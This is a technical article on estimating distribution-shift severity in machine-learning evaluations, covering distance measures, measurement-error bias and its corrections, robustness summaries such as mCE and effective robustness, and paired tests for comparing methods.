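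Across all the corrupted test sets, the rank correlation between Fréchet distance and ResNet-50's error was 0.964. Large exceptions were still possible, because a straight-line fit on distance explained 86 percent of the variance in error. If the error rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, roughly one in twelve pairs of sets at the same distance would differ in error by 14 points or more. Distance could therefore separate mild corruption from severe corruption but could not reliably order two sets with similar distances.

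Xie and colleagues got better predictions from a score that needs no reference data. They grouped the test images by predicted class and measured how far apart the groups were in the model's features. The score explained 99 percent of the variance for the same network. It depends on how well the model separates the classes, which is more directly related to accuracy than the overall movement of the features is. Even a close fit on corrupted images may not carry over to natural shifts, as Guillory and colleagues found with the Fréchet distance.

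*Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity Using Wasserstein Distance* (2025) reported correlations above 0.60 between the distance separating time-series datasets and the loss of forecasting models. Bishi and colleagues, who cite that result, tested the narrower question of whether distance can rank the conditions within one dataset, such as weekends and off-peak hours in San Diego. A distance could predict loss across datasets and still fail to rank conditions within one.

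#### Distances in a model's own features

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained a network that takes a whole dataset as input and estimates mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. To predict when the network would fail, they measured the average distance between its internal representation of each new dataset and the ten nearest representations from 50,000 training datasets. The rank correlation between this distance and the network's squared error was almost 0.7. The network's confidence intervals also contained the true value less often at larger distances, but that correlation was only about −0.3.

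This test favoured distance as a measure of severity because the researchers could sample the network's actual training data and the same formula defined the right answer for every dataset. Most of the ranking mistakes involved datasets close to the training data, where the distances were similar and so were the network's errors.

In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (July 2026), Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues reported an even stronger relation in heart ultrasound. They trained models to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and tested them on images from other datasets. The models' Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 to 1.

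Across 15 pairs of datasets, the Wasserstein-1 distance averaged over the outlining models' features had a correlation of −0.94 with Dice. The correlation was −0.83 when the features came from a network trained only to compress and reconstruct the images. Distances based on the outlining models' features probably tracked Dice more closely because those features reflect what matters for the task.

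The figure of −0.94 is probably optimistic. Elyasi and colleagues tried 40 combinations of distance and features, and this was the strongest of the results they highlighted. The 15 pairs come from only six datasets, so they aren't independent. Leaving out one unusual dataset, CAMUS, also made the relation much weaker. The researchers call the analysis exploratory for these reasons.

For each pair of datasets, the researchers averaged the scores from both directions where both were available, which also hid differences between them. A model trained on CAMUS scored 0.51 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while a model trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS. Wasserstein-1 distance is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

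How easily datasets could be told apart predicted harm even less well. A simple classifier identified an image's dataset with about 97 percent accuracy, averaged over the datasets. But the models' scores on unfamiliar datasets ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so easily recognisable differences did not always cause large losses.

### Conditions for using distance as a guide

An evaluator has more reason to expect distance to track harm under the following conditions:

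- The relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Adding noise to a photograph usually meets this condition, but moving a model to a new hospital may not.
- The distance uses features that affect the model's predictions, after the same preprocessing the model receives. In the ultrasound study, cropping images to the scanned area and resizing them without distortion raised one model's score on another dataset from 0.30 to 0.78. A distance measured before cropping would have included differences that no longer affected the model.
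- The shifts are of the same kind. An evaluator with both new users and older data should check the relation between distance and harm separately for each.
- The batches would be about equally difficult without the shift. If they wouldn't, the evaluator can compare the model with a simple baseline on each batch, as in the traffic study.
- The distances differ by a wide margin. A small difference may say little about which batch will do more harm, even when both distances are accurate.

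Measuring severity with each model's own features can make it hard to compare models on one scale. Distances from a shared frozen encoder are better for that comparison, but they may track any one model's performance less closely.

Evaluators can use earlier labeled batches to check whether a distance predicts harm, provided they hold out whole sources rather than random examples. Elyasi and colleagues held out whole datasets to test a model that predicted the drop in a segmentation model's Dice score from many image features and distances. It explained 61 percent of the variance when the test dataset was new, but only 48 percent when the segmentation model's training dataset was new. A relation that holds for one model's past data may therefore be less reliable for a model trained on a different dataset.

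An evaluator with too few labels for such a test can still use distance to help choose which batches to label. Some labels should go to batches with small distances, because labeling from the largest distance to the smallest would have left San Diego's weekends until last.

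## Errors in the severity estimate

A distance can track harm closely and still give a misleading degradation curve, because evaluators compute it from a finite number of examples. A batch's true severity is the score that the same distance would give with unlimited examples from the same source. Measured severity differs from it by an error:

measured severity = true severity + error

Correcting for batch-size bias can make this error average about zero, but individual batches still score too high or too low. Epidemiologists often face the same problem when they relate disease to things they can't measure exactly, such as diet or air pollution. In their simplest model, classical error, the error averages zero and is unrelated to both the true value and the outcome.

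### Flattened slopes

The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of severity and accuracy divided by the variance of severity. Classical error leaves the covariance unchanged but adds its own variance to the denominator. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, give the standard result:

measured slope = true slope × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The reliability of the severity score is the variance of true severity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement error. If both variances are 1, the reliability is 0.5. A method that loses 10 points of accuracy per unit of severity then appears to lose 5, and a method that loses 4 appears to lose 2. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points per unit to 3. Statisticians use the term "attenuation" for this flattening of the slopes.

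The fitted line also gives the wrong accuracy on unshifted data. Suppose the steeper method scores 90 percent at severity 0 and the batches have an average severity of 2, so its average accuracy is 70 percent. The fitted line passes through that average, but with a slope of −5 it gives only 80 percent at severity 0.

Adding more batches doesn't remove the bias. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to its expected value, but that value is still wrong, as van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods*.

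When an evaluator uses the same batches and severity scores for every method, attenuation shrinks all the slopes by the same factor and preserves their order. The order can change if the reliability of the severity scores differs between methods, for example because the evaluator tested them on different batches. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, true slopes of −10 and −8 appear as −5 and −7.2, which reverses their order.

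Reliability also depends on how much true severity varies across batches. If that variance is 4 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.8, and a true slope of −10 appears as −8. A study of very different hospitals could therefore report steeper degradation than a study of similar ones, even with the same model and severity measure.

Error in the severity score also weakens its correlation with harm. If only the severity score contains error, the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, so a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.57 when the reliability is 0.5. A weak correlation between distance and harm may therefore mean that the distance is relevant but noisy.

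Attenuation is only an average tendency. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that chance can exaggerate a slope in any one dataset, and that errors related to the outcome can bias it in either direction. Such errors are likely when evaluators measure severity and accuracy on the same examples. A few blurred photographs that land in a batch by chance can raise its severity score and lower its accuracy. If true severity and its measurement error each have a variance of 1, a covariance of −3 between that error and chance variation in accuracy would make a flat curve appear to fall by 1.5 points per unit of severity. In simulations by Canen and Enamorado, uncorrected slopes were sometimes close to half their true size and sometimes well above it.

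Severity that an evaluator sets usually has a different kind of error from severity that is estimated. When an evaluator chooses a fog level, the damage to each image varies around that level, whereas an estimated score varies around the true value. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* calls the first kind Berkson error and explains that it doesn't bias the slope of a straight line. It can still make a sudden drop in performance look more gradual, because each level mixes milder and more severe images.

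### Sudden failures that look gradual

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on every batch with a true severity below 3 and 30 percent on every batch above it. Suppose also that true severities are spread evenly over a wide range and that the error in measured severity is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The mean accuracy at each measured severity is then a weighted average of 90 and 30 percent.

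| Measured severity | Chance that true severity is above 3 (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 89 |
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 84 | 40 |
| 5 | 98 | 31 |

The averages suggest graceful degradation, although the model collapses at a single point.

Economists have the same difficulty when they study rules that apply below a fixed income. Pei and Shen (2016), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, studied Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, which had a strict income limit. Coverage should change abruptly at the limit, but in survey data, where reported income contains errors, it changed smoothly. They show that any continuous error, however small, turns a true jump into an S-shaped curve. Dong and Kolesár (2021), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, found that 23 percent of the papers they surveyed using such cut-offs had this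 kind of error in the variable the cut-off applies to. The smoothing can help their method, which needs smooth curves on each side of the cut-off, but in a severity study it hides the failure the evaluator is looking for.

Plotting each batch's accuracy separately can reveal a sudden collapse that averaging hides. In the example, about half the batches with a measured severity of 3 score near 90 percent and half near 30. If the decline were gradual, many would score near 60. This check needs batches large enough to estimate accuracy fairly precisely, and it can fail if each batch mixes mild and severe examples.

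Another check is to repeat the analysis with larger batches from the same sources. For many distance measures, quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the standard deviation of the error. In the example, accuracy would then be about 89 percent at measured severity 2 and 31 percent at 4, so the decline would look much steeper, whereas a truly gradual decline would change less.

### Regression to the mean in the extreme bins

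A batch can get a very high severity score because its true severity is high, because its error is large and positive, or both. Its score on fresh examples from the same source will therefore tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found in the nineteenth century that the children of tall or short parents tended to be closer to average height than their parents were.

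If true severities and errors are both normal with a variance of 1, batches that score 2 units above average have an average true severity only 1 unit above it. The most severe bin is therefore milder than its label suggests, and the mildest bin more severe, so the model looks more robust in the most severe bin than it is. Small batches make this worse because their larger errors put them in the extreme bins more often, even if their scores are right on average.

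Two batches with the same score can have different expected severities if they come from different sources. Suppose true severity averages 2 at one hospital and 6 at another, and that the variance of true severity within each hospital and the variance of the score's error are both 1. Batches that score 4 then have an average true severity of 3 at the first hospital and 5 at the second, so comparing them is unfair even within the same bin.

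This kind of mismatch affected ImageNet-v2, a test set that Recht and colleagues built to replicate ImageNet's. They matched the two sets by selection frequency, the share of human annotators who say that an image fits its label. They estimated this frequency from about ten annotators per image, then chose new photographs so that each frequency range held the same share of images as in the original set. Models still scored about 12 points lower on the new set.

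*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the match failed. The new photographs came from a pool with generally lower selection frequencies, so a high score from that pool was more likely to be due to luck. The first measured selection frequencies averaged 71 percent for the original set and 73 percent for the new one. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 annotators, the averages were 85.2 and 80.7 percent. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

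A batch's severity score can put it in the wrong bin by chance, just as a fair coin can be mistaken for one that always lands heads. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each, about one in a thousand will land heads every time. Looking at the same ten flips again can't expose the mistake, but new flips can. Evaluators can therefore use one score to assign batches to bins, then estimate each bin's average severity from fresh examples.

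### Severity scores that depend on a competitor

Noise can distort a comparison even when it is unrelated to the models. A different problem arises when one of the competing models supplies the severity score. Take four equally common groups of batches and two models with the same average accuracy:

| Batches | Model A's accuracy (%) | Model B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Group 2 | 90 | 60 |
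| Group 3 | 60 | 90 |
| Group 4 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose severity is the drop in A's confidence, and A is less confident where it is less accurate. Groups 1 and 2 then form the mild bin and groups 3 and 4 the severe one. A's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent between the bins, while B's stays at 75. Using B's confidence would reverse the result. If A were instead overconfident on its worst batches, those batches would be placed in the mild bin, and A's failures on them would not be counted as failures under severe shift.

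In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of using one model to select hard examples. They trained many simple classifiers on a language model's internal features and removed the test examples that these classifiers usually got right. They did this separately with 18 language models, then evaluated all 18 on each filtered test set.

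On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and models did much worse when they shared a pretrained base with the filtering model. Some of the changes in ranking were probably due to chance, because many scores on the hardest sets were close together and not far above guessing.

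A score based on one model can still be useful for monitoring that model. *When to Trust a PFN* combines changes in a model's internal features with the drop in its confidence. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the confidence drop tracks the model's loss of accuracy.

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly weights the shift in each input feature by how much a model relies on it. If one feature shifts by 0.5 and another by 0.1, a model that gives the first feature 90 percent of the weight has an effective shift of 0.46, while a model with the opposite weights has one of 0.14. Both numbers may be useful, but plotting each model's performance against its own effective shift would hide the robustness that the second model gains by relying less on the feature that shifted most.

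### Bins formed from the errors they report

The severity estimate can also be circular when evaluators use the same labelled errors to sort batches into severity bins and to report accuracy within each bin. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent on every source, and each batch has 100 examples. Batch accuracies will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If an evaluator calls the least accurate quarter of batches "severe" and the most accurate quarter "mild", the two bins will average about 75 and 85 percent. New examples from the same sources would average 80 percent in both bins.

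*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls the use of the same data for both selection and analysis "double dipping". Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before an intervention and then compare how the groups change. Even if the intervention did nothing, regression to the mean would tend to raise activity in the low group and lower it in the high group.

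Reusing data is sometimes acceptable, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against a general rule that researchers may use data only once. Equal-count bins, for example, are acceptable because their edges depend only on the severity scores. Harm bins like those of Amoukou and colleagues carry some risk because the labels that determine a shift's bin also determine the true error used to score each estimate.

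### Separating severity from performance

Measuring severity with a frozen encoder from outside the comparison, as Yang and colleagues did for images, prevents any of the compared models from defining the severity scale. But the estimate can still favour a model that shares the encoder's training data or pretrained base, as the results of Phang and colleagues suggest. The encoder may also miss changes that affect every model in the comparison.

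Even with an outside scorer, the same unusual examples can affect both severity and accuracy. Evaluators can prevent this by splitting each batch at random and measuring severity on one half and accuracy on the other, but the smaller sample makes the severity score noisier. If true severity and measurement error each have a variance of 1, and halving the sample doubles only the error variance, reliability falls from one half to one third, and a true slope of −10 appears as −3.3 instead of −5.

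Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some precision in the performance estimate but doesn't remove the attenuation. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022), a medical study, averages estimates over many random splits instead of just two. If the severity measure needs only inputs, evaluators can also compute it on separate unlabelled examples from the same source and use all the labelled ones to measure accuracy.

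Random halves of a batch still share anything peculiar to the whole batch. If a scanner was faulty for one day, images from that day will probably appear in both halves. Splitting by day can prevent this when a batch covers several days.

### Measuring and correcting the error

If the two halves of each batch are scored separately for severity, and the scores have independent errors of equal variance, the correlation r between them across batches estimates the reliability of a half-batch score. The average of the two scores has reliability 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.5 when r is one third. If the slope measured with the averaged score is −5, dividing it by 0.5 recovers the true slope of −10.

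A reliable correction needs many batches. With only 12, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. Even when the reliability is known, dividing the slope by 0.5 also doubles its standard error, so the correction widens the gap between two methods without strengthening the evidence for it. Berglund (2012) notes in *Regression dilution bias* that correction isn't right for every purpose. An operator who wants to predict accuracy from equally noisy scores on similar batches should use the uncorrected line.

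Canen and Enamorado propose using measures from independent splits as instruments for one another, which avoids estimating reliability separately. For severity, the corrected slope would be

covariance of accuracy on half 1 with severity on half 2 / covariance of the two severity scores

The independent errors don't contribute to either covariance on average. With a true slope of −10 and a true variance of 1, the ratio is −10/1, which equals the true slope. In simulations, the corrected estimates were often within 0.01 of the true value. In a reanalysis of a study of gendered speech in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50 to 100 percent. The method needs large samples and independent errors, and this version corrects only the slope of a straight line.

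#### Simulation extrapolation

Simulation extrapolation, or SIMEX, can also correct curves. It adds more error to see how the result changes, then works backwards:

1. Estimate the variance of the error in the severity scores.
2. Add random noise to the scores, so that the total error variance becomes, for example, two and then three times the original. Repeat this many times at each amount and average the results.
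3. Fit a curve that relates the result to the amount of added error.
4. Extend the curve back to the point where the total error would be zero.

If the true slope is −10 and true severity and its measurement error both have variance 1, the estimated slope is −5 with the original error, −3.3 with twice the error variance and −2.5 with three times. Extrapolating to zero error with the correct curve recovers −10, but a quadratic curve through these three points gives only −7.5. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) stresses that SIMEX depends on choosing the right kind of curve.

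Evaluators can apply simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) to severity bins by sorting the batches into bins again each time they add noise. *Correcting for bias due to categorisation based on cluster analysis* (2023) uses a related method for groups formed from imprecise measurements. When batches differ in size, their error variances also differ. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) points to a version of SIMEX for this case, which requires repeated measurements.

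*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 combinations of error correction and curve fitting on 1,500 simulated datasets. During the first stages, the teams applying the methods didn't know the true curves. A version of SIMEX that corrects each point on the curve separately was the most accurate overall, although the researchers had expected SIMEX to do worse than the others. No method was best for every curve shape, and even the best combination's typical squared error was about 2.5 times that of the same kind of curve fitted to error-free data.

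The study's datasets had 2,000 to 30,000 observations, while a severity evaluation may have only a few dozen batches. Two of the study's true curves bent at a threshold, but neither jumped, so the results don't show that SIMEX can recover a sudden collapse. In the earlier collapse example, quadratic extrapolation from the same three amounts of error changes the averages of 80, 60 and 40 percent to about 88, 60 and 32. This makes the fall steeper, but the corrected accuracy at severity 2.5 is still only 76 percent, when the true value is 90.

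### Repeating the analysis with another measure

A comparison is more convincing if it gives the same result with a second severity measure that has different weaknesses. Bishi and colleagues cite evidence that performance estimates based on the Fréchet distance and on MMD have both been unreliable for images, so neither is safe to use alone. If two measures rank the methods differently by how fast they degrade, the evaluator should report both results, since choosing the more favourable one would add more bias.

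Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence that the severity estimate is correct when the measures share errors. If two distances are computed from the same batch with the same encoder, the same unusual images can affect both, and neither can detect a change that the encoder doesn't capture. Using a different encoder and fresh examples for the second measure makes the check more independent.

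## Comparing methods and reporting results

Even with a sound severity scale, the choice of summary can determine which method looks best. The most complete result is each method's performance P(s) at every severity level s, where P(0) is its performance on reference data. Dünkel and colleagues urge researchers to publish these per-level scores, from which all the usual summaries are calculated.

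### Absolute and relative drops

Harm is an absolute drop, P(0) − P(s). Dividing it by P(0) gives the relative drop.

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95 to 76 percent under a shift, and another's falls from 60 to 45 percent. The first loses 19 points, or 20 percent of its original accuracy, and the second loses 15 points, or 25 percent. The first model degrades more in absolute terms but less in relative terms, and it is more accurate both before and after the shift.

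Counting errors instead of correct answers changes the comparison again. The first model's error rate rises almost fivefold, from 5 to 24 percent, while the second's rises less than 1.4-fold, from 40 to 55 percent. Forecasters often report such ratios, as Bishi and colleagues did for traffic, but they penalise a model that starts with few errors.

Real results can differ just as sharply. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models that estimate a quantity from other sensors' readings, such as heart rate from a wristband. They simulated ten kinds of fault at 20 severity levels, in one sensor at a time. The table shows three of their nine models on the heart-rate data, with errors in beats per minute. The errors on clean data can be calculated from the next two columns.

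| Model | Error on clean data | Average error under faults | Ratio | Crossing severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.3 | 10.3 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

ModernTCN had the lowest average error under faults of the nine models and the highest ratio. Someone who needs accurate heart rates should prefer it to PatchTSMixer, which had the lowest ratio but about twice the error.

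The last column gives the lowest severity at which any single fault makes the model no better than always predicting the training average. Brandt and colleagues introduced this measure to catch failures that don't show up in averages, and PatchTSMixer reaches this point at the mildest level. However, one of the ten faults is a sensor stuck at a constant value. At severity 0.05 that value is close to the sensor's average, but the readings carry no more information than they do at severity 1. A low value in this column may therefore mean that a model depends heavily on one sensor, rather than that it is sensitive to small disturbances.

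### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed two summaries for ImageNet-C. For corruption c, let E(s, c) be a model's error rate at level s. The corruption error divides the model's total by AlexNet's:

CE(c) = sum over s of E(s, c) for the model / sum over s of E(s, c) for AlexNet

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the 15 corruptions. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on undamaged images, E(0), at every level:

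relative CE(c) = sum over s of [E(s, c) − E(0)] for the model / sum over s of [E(s, c) − E(0)] for AlexNet

The first formula measures how many errors a model makes on damaged images, and the second measures how many errors the damage adds. The table shows both results for ResNet-50, calculated from published figures. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9 percent of undamaged images, and AlexNet misclassifies 43.5 percent.

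| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error | CE | Added by damage: AlexNet | Added by damage: ResNet-50 | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32.2 | 57% | 13.0 | 8.3 | 64% |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 73.5 | 89% | 39.1 | 49.6 | 127% |

Under glass blur, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet but loses more of the accuracy it had on clean images. Over all 15 corruptions, its mean corruption error (mCE) is 76.7 percent, against 100 for AlexNet by definition. Using relative mCE, which measures the increase in error from clean to corrupted images, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness had barely changed between the two generations of network, and had perhaps declined.

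The relative version becomes unstable when the reference model hardly degrades. If a shift lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 1 point and a new model's by 3 points, the new model scores 300 percent, although both losses are small. Researchers still use AlexNet as the reference for continuity with earlier results. In CNS-Bench, for example, the relative error was 0.61 for DeiT3 and 0.93 for a standard vision transformer.

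### Averages, areas and worst levels

The area under the degradation curve, divided by the range of severity, is the expected performance if every severity in the range is equally likely. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, used it for adversarial changes of strength ε up to a limit L:

expected accuracy = (1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ accuracy(ε) dε

One study compared two ways of training a vision transformer to recognise dog breeds. Training against full-strength attacks throughout gave 56.4 percent accuracy on clean images and 20.0 percent under the strongest attacks. Increasing the attack strength gradually during training gave 70.7 and 15.7 percent. The first method is more accurate under the strongest attacks, but the second has a larger area under the accuracy curve, with an expected accuracy of 41.6 percent against 36.9 percent.

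With only a few levels, evaluators usually approximate the area by joining neighbouring scores with straight lines. For levels 0 to 4 this gives

area = [P(0)/2 + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)/2] / 4

The first and last levels count half as much as the others, which can affect a comparison. The invented models A and B both average 70 percent. From level 0 to level 4, A scores 90, 88, 80, 60 and 32 percent, and B scores 76, 74, 71, 67 and 62 percent.

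| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of levels 0 to 4 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| Average of levels 1 to 4 | 65 | 68.5 | B |
| Area under the curve | 72.3 | 70.3 | A |
| Area divided by P(0) | 0.80 | 0.92 | B |
| Absolute drop at level 4, points | 58 | 14 | B |
| Relative drop at level 4 | 64% | 18% | B |
| Score at the worst level | 32 | 62 | B |

The first three rows are reasonable definitions of average performance, but they give three different results. An evaluator who reports an average should therefore state whether it includes unshifted data and how it weights the levels.

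The area under a curve of performance against severity is also useful only if the severity levels are in a meaningful order. *VLM-RobustBench* checks this for each model and corruption by recording whether a milder level ever does more harm than a stronger one. Such violations were common. Glass blur did the most harm at its lowest level, so the area under its curve wouldn't show how performance degrades as severity increases.

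The relative area can exceed 1. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) changed the position, size or background of objects in photographs and tested five object detectors. They calculated relative area from average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are right. The average relative area was 0.57 when they rotated objects and 1.05 when they enlarged them, so enlargement helped. On plain-coloured backgrounds, one detector's relative area was also 1.05, even though it detected fewer objects. A second performance measure, such as the number of missed objects, would show this drop in detections.

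Worst-bin performance is the lowest score in any bin. It is useful when one kind of failure is unacceptable, but it is biased downwards, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be an underestimate. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent in each of five bins and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, its worst-bin score will average about 76.5 percent. Choosing the bin of interest in advance, usually the most severe one, avoids this bias.

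### Weighting by expected use

If an evaluator knows how often each severity level will occur, the natural summary is a weighted average:

expected performance = sum over s of w(s) × P(s)

Here w(s) is the share of use at level s. Suppose levels 0 to 4 make up 50, 25, 15, 8 and 2 percent of use. Model A then averages 84.4 percent and model B averages 73.8 percent, so A is clearly better unless errors under severe shift do much more harm than other errors.

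How much more costly can be worked out. In every 100 uses, A makes 14.2 errors at levels 0 to 3 and 1.36 at level 4, while B makes 25.49 and 0.76. If an error at level 4 costs k times as much as any other, the two models cost the same when

14.2 + 1.36k = 25.49 + 0.76k

which gives a k of about 19. An operator should choose B only if a failure at level 4 is more than 19 times as bad as an ordinary one. That may be true of a medical device and is unlikely for a photo album.

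The operator may not need to choose one model for all conditions if the conditions are known before each prediction. In San Diego, Bishi and colleagues used validation data to pick the best of three forecasters separately for weekdays and weekends. They chose Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. Switching between them gave an average error of 20.5 vehicles per interval over the whole test period, compared with 21.7 for Chronos-2 alone and 22.2 for TimesFM alone.

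Researchers who don't know how often each severity level occurs usually weight all levels equally. Publishing the per-level scores lets readers apply their own weights.

### Failure points and rankings

For an example with the correct label c, the failure point is

failure point = min { s : f(x_s) ≠ c }

where x_s is the example at severity s and f is the model. The failure-point distribution is a histogram of these values over all examples. It needs the same example at every level, so it suits set severity and rarely suits estimated severity.

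Some examples never fail within the tested range, so the mean failure point is undefined, but the median may still exist. If every example that A gets wrong stays wrong at higher levels, 40 percent have failed by level 3 and 68 percent by level 4, so A's median failure point is level 4. Only 38 percent of B's examples have failed by level 4, so its median lies beyond the tested range. When a model gets some examples right again at higher levels, the share that have never failed is lower than the accuracy at that level, so the curves for these two measures should have different labels.

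To measure whether the order of methods changes between two levels, evaluators can use Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

On San Diego traffic, Bishi and colleagues ranked six models, which form 15 pairs. Kendall's τ between the weekday and weekend rankings was 0.33, so 10 pairs kept their order and 5 swapped. On Los Angeles weekends, with seven models and 21 pairs, τ was 0.905, so one pair swapped. τ gives a swap between the two worst models the same weight as one between the two best, and it ignores how far apart the models' scores were. It is a good guide to which levels need a closer look, but judging whether a swap matters requires looking at the scores.

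### Clean accuracy and effective robustness

A model may do well under shift simply because it is accurate in general. Across the 13 image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), accuracy on undamaged images predicted the ranking on new kinds of corruption almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For these models, reporting accuracy under corruption would have added little to reporting clean accuracy.

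The drop in accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a poor model has little accuracy to lose. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict where road users will go next, including a deliberately naive one that is given neither the map nor the positions of other road users. In a test with many irrelevant road users, the naive model came second of five on stability, which compares a model's errors with its own errors when there is no shift. Yet the best of its six predictions of a final position was wrong by 12.8 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for Wayformer, which came third on stability. *ControlledShifts* therefore reports stability together with quality, the ratio of the naive model's error to the tested model's.

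Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a more precise adjustment called effective robustness. It is the accuracy a model has under shift beyond what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect:

1. Test many ordinary models on both the reference data and the shifted data.
2. Convert each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Fit a straight line that predicts the shifted logit from the reference logit.
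3. For a new model, use the line to predict its shifted accuracy from its reference accuracy, and convert the prediction back to a percentage.
4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

Taori and colleagues fitted the line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. On ImageNetV2, the line explained almost all the variation between them.

Effective robustness and the absolute drop can rank models differently. Suppose the line puts the logit of shifted accuracy 0.7 below the logit of clean accuracy. A model with 90 percent clean accuracy should then score about 81.7 percent under shift, and one with 80 percent should score about 66.5. If they actually score 80 and 68, the first model has the smaller drop, 10 points against 12, but it is 1.7 points below the line while the second is 1.5 points above it.

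A method with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily worth using. On short video clips where the researchers scored each model on its worst nearby frame, models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they were less accurate under shift than the same kind of network without the special training, by 8.5 points on average for ResNet-50. Their effective robustness was positive because it is measured against the accuracy expected from a model's performance without shift, and that expectation was low for these models. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a method improve both effective robustness and accuracy under shift. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where 98 models built to resist adversarial changes were on average 12 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model.

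The result also depends on which models are used to fit the line. Models trained on far more data often lie above it, as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) notes, but one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. A single line may also fit poorly. ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and the trend bends sharply at that network's accuracy, so Taori and colleagues fitted it in two pieces.

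The reference accuracy is questionable when models have different training data. ImageNet accuracy measures performance on familiar data for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on photographs from elsewhere. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual measure of effective robustness "single-ID" because it relies on one reference test set, and plots the same accuracy under shift against accuracy on two different reference test sets.

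In a severity-stratified test, each level needs its own fitted line, because the expected drop in accuracy grows with severity. A study of two or three methods has too few models to fit a line, but it can plot each method's clean accuracy next to its degradation curve, or compare versions of the methods with similar clean accuracy.

### Testing the gap between two methods

The evaluator should test both methods on the same batches and subtract one score from the other within each batch. Some batches are harder than others for any method, and subtraction removes most of that variation. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points over 16 batches, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. The gap between the averages has a standard error of 2.1 points if the evaluator treats the two sets as unrelated, but 0.7 points if the evaluator pairs them by batch. A gap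 of 2 points would be unremarkable in the unpaired analysis, but pairing makes it fairly strong evidence that the methods differ.

A sign-flip test turns the paired gaps into a p-value. If the methods were equally good, each batch's gap would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the evaluator reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the real one. Five batches allow 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and a bin with only five batches can't reach the 5 percent level however large the gap is.

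#### Does the gap change with severity?

Researchers often use severity studies to show that one method holds up better than another as shift grows. Finding a significant gap between the methods in the severe bin but not in the mild bin is not enough to show this. Suppose the gap is 4 points in the severe bin and 2 in the mild bin, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the severe-bin gap is significant at the 5 percent level, but the difference between the gaps is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is weak evidence of any change.

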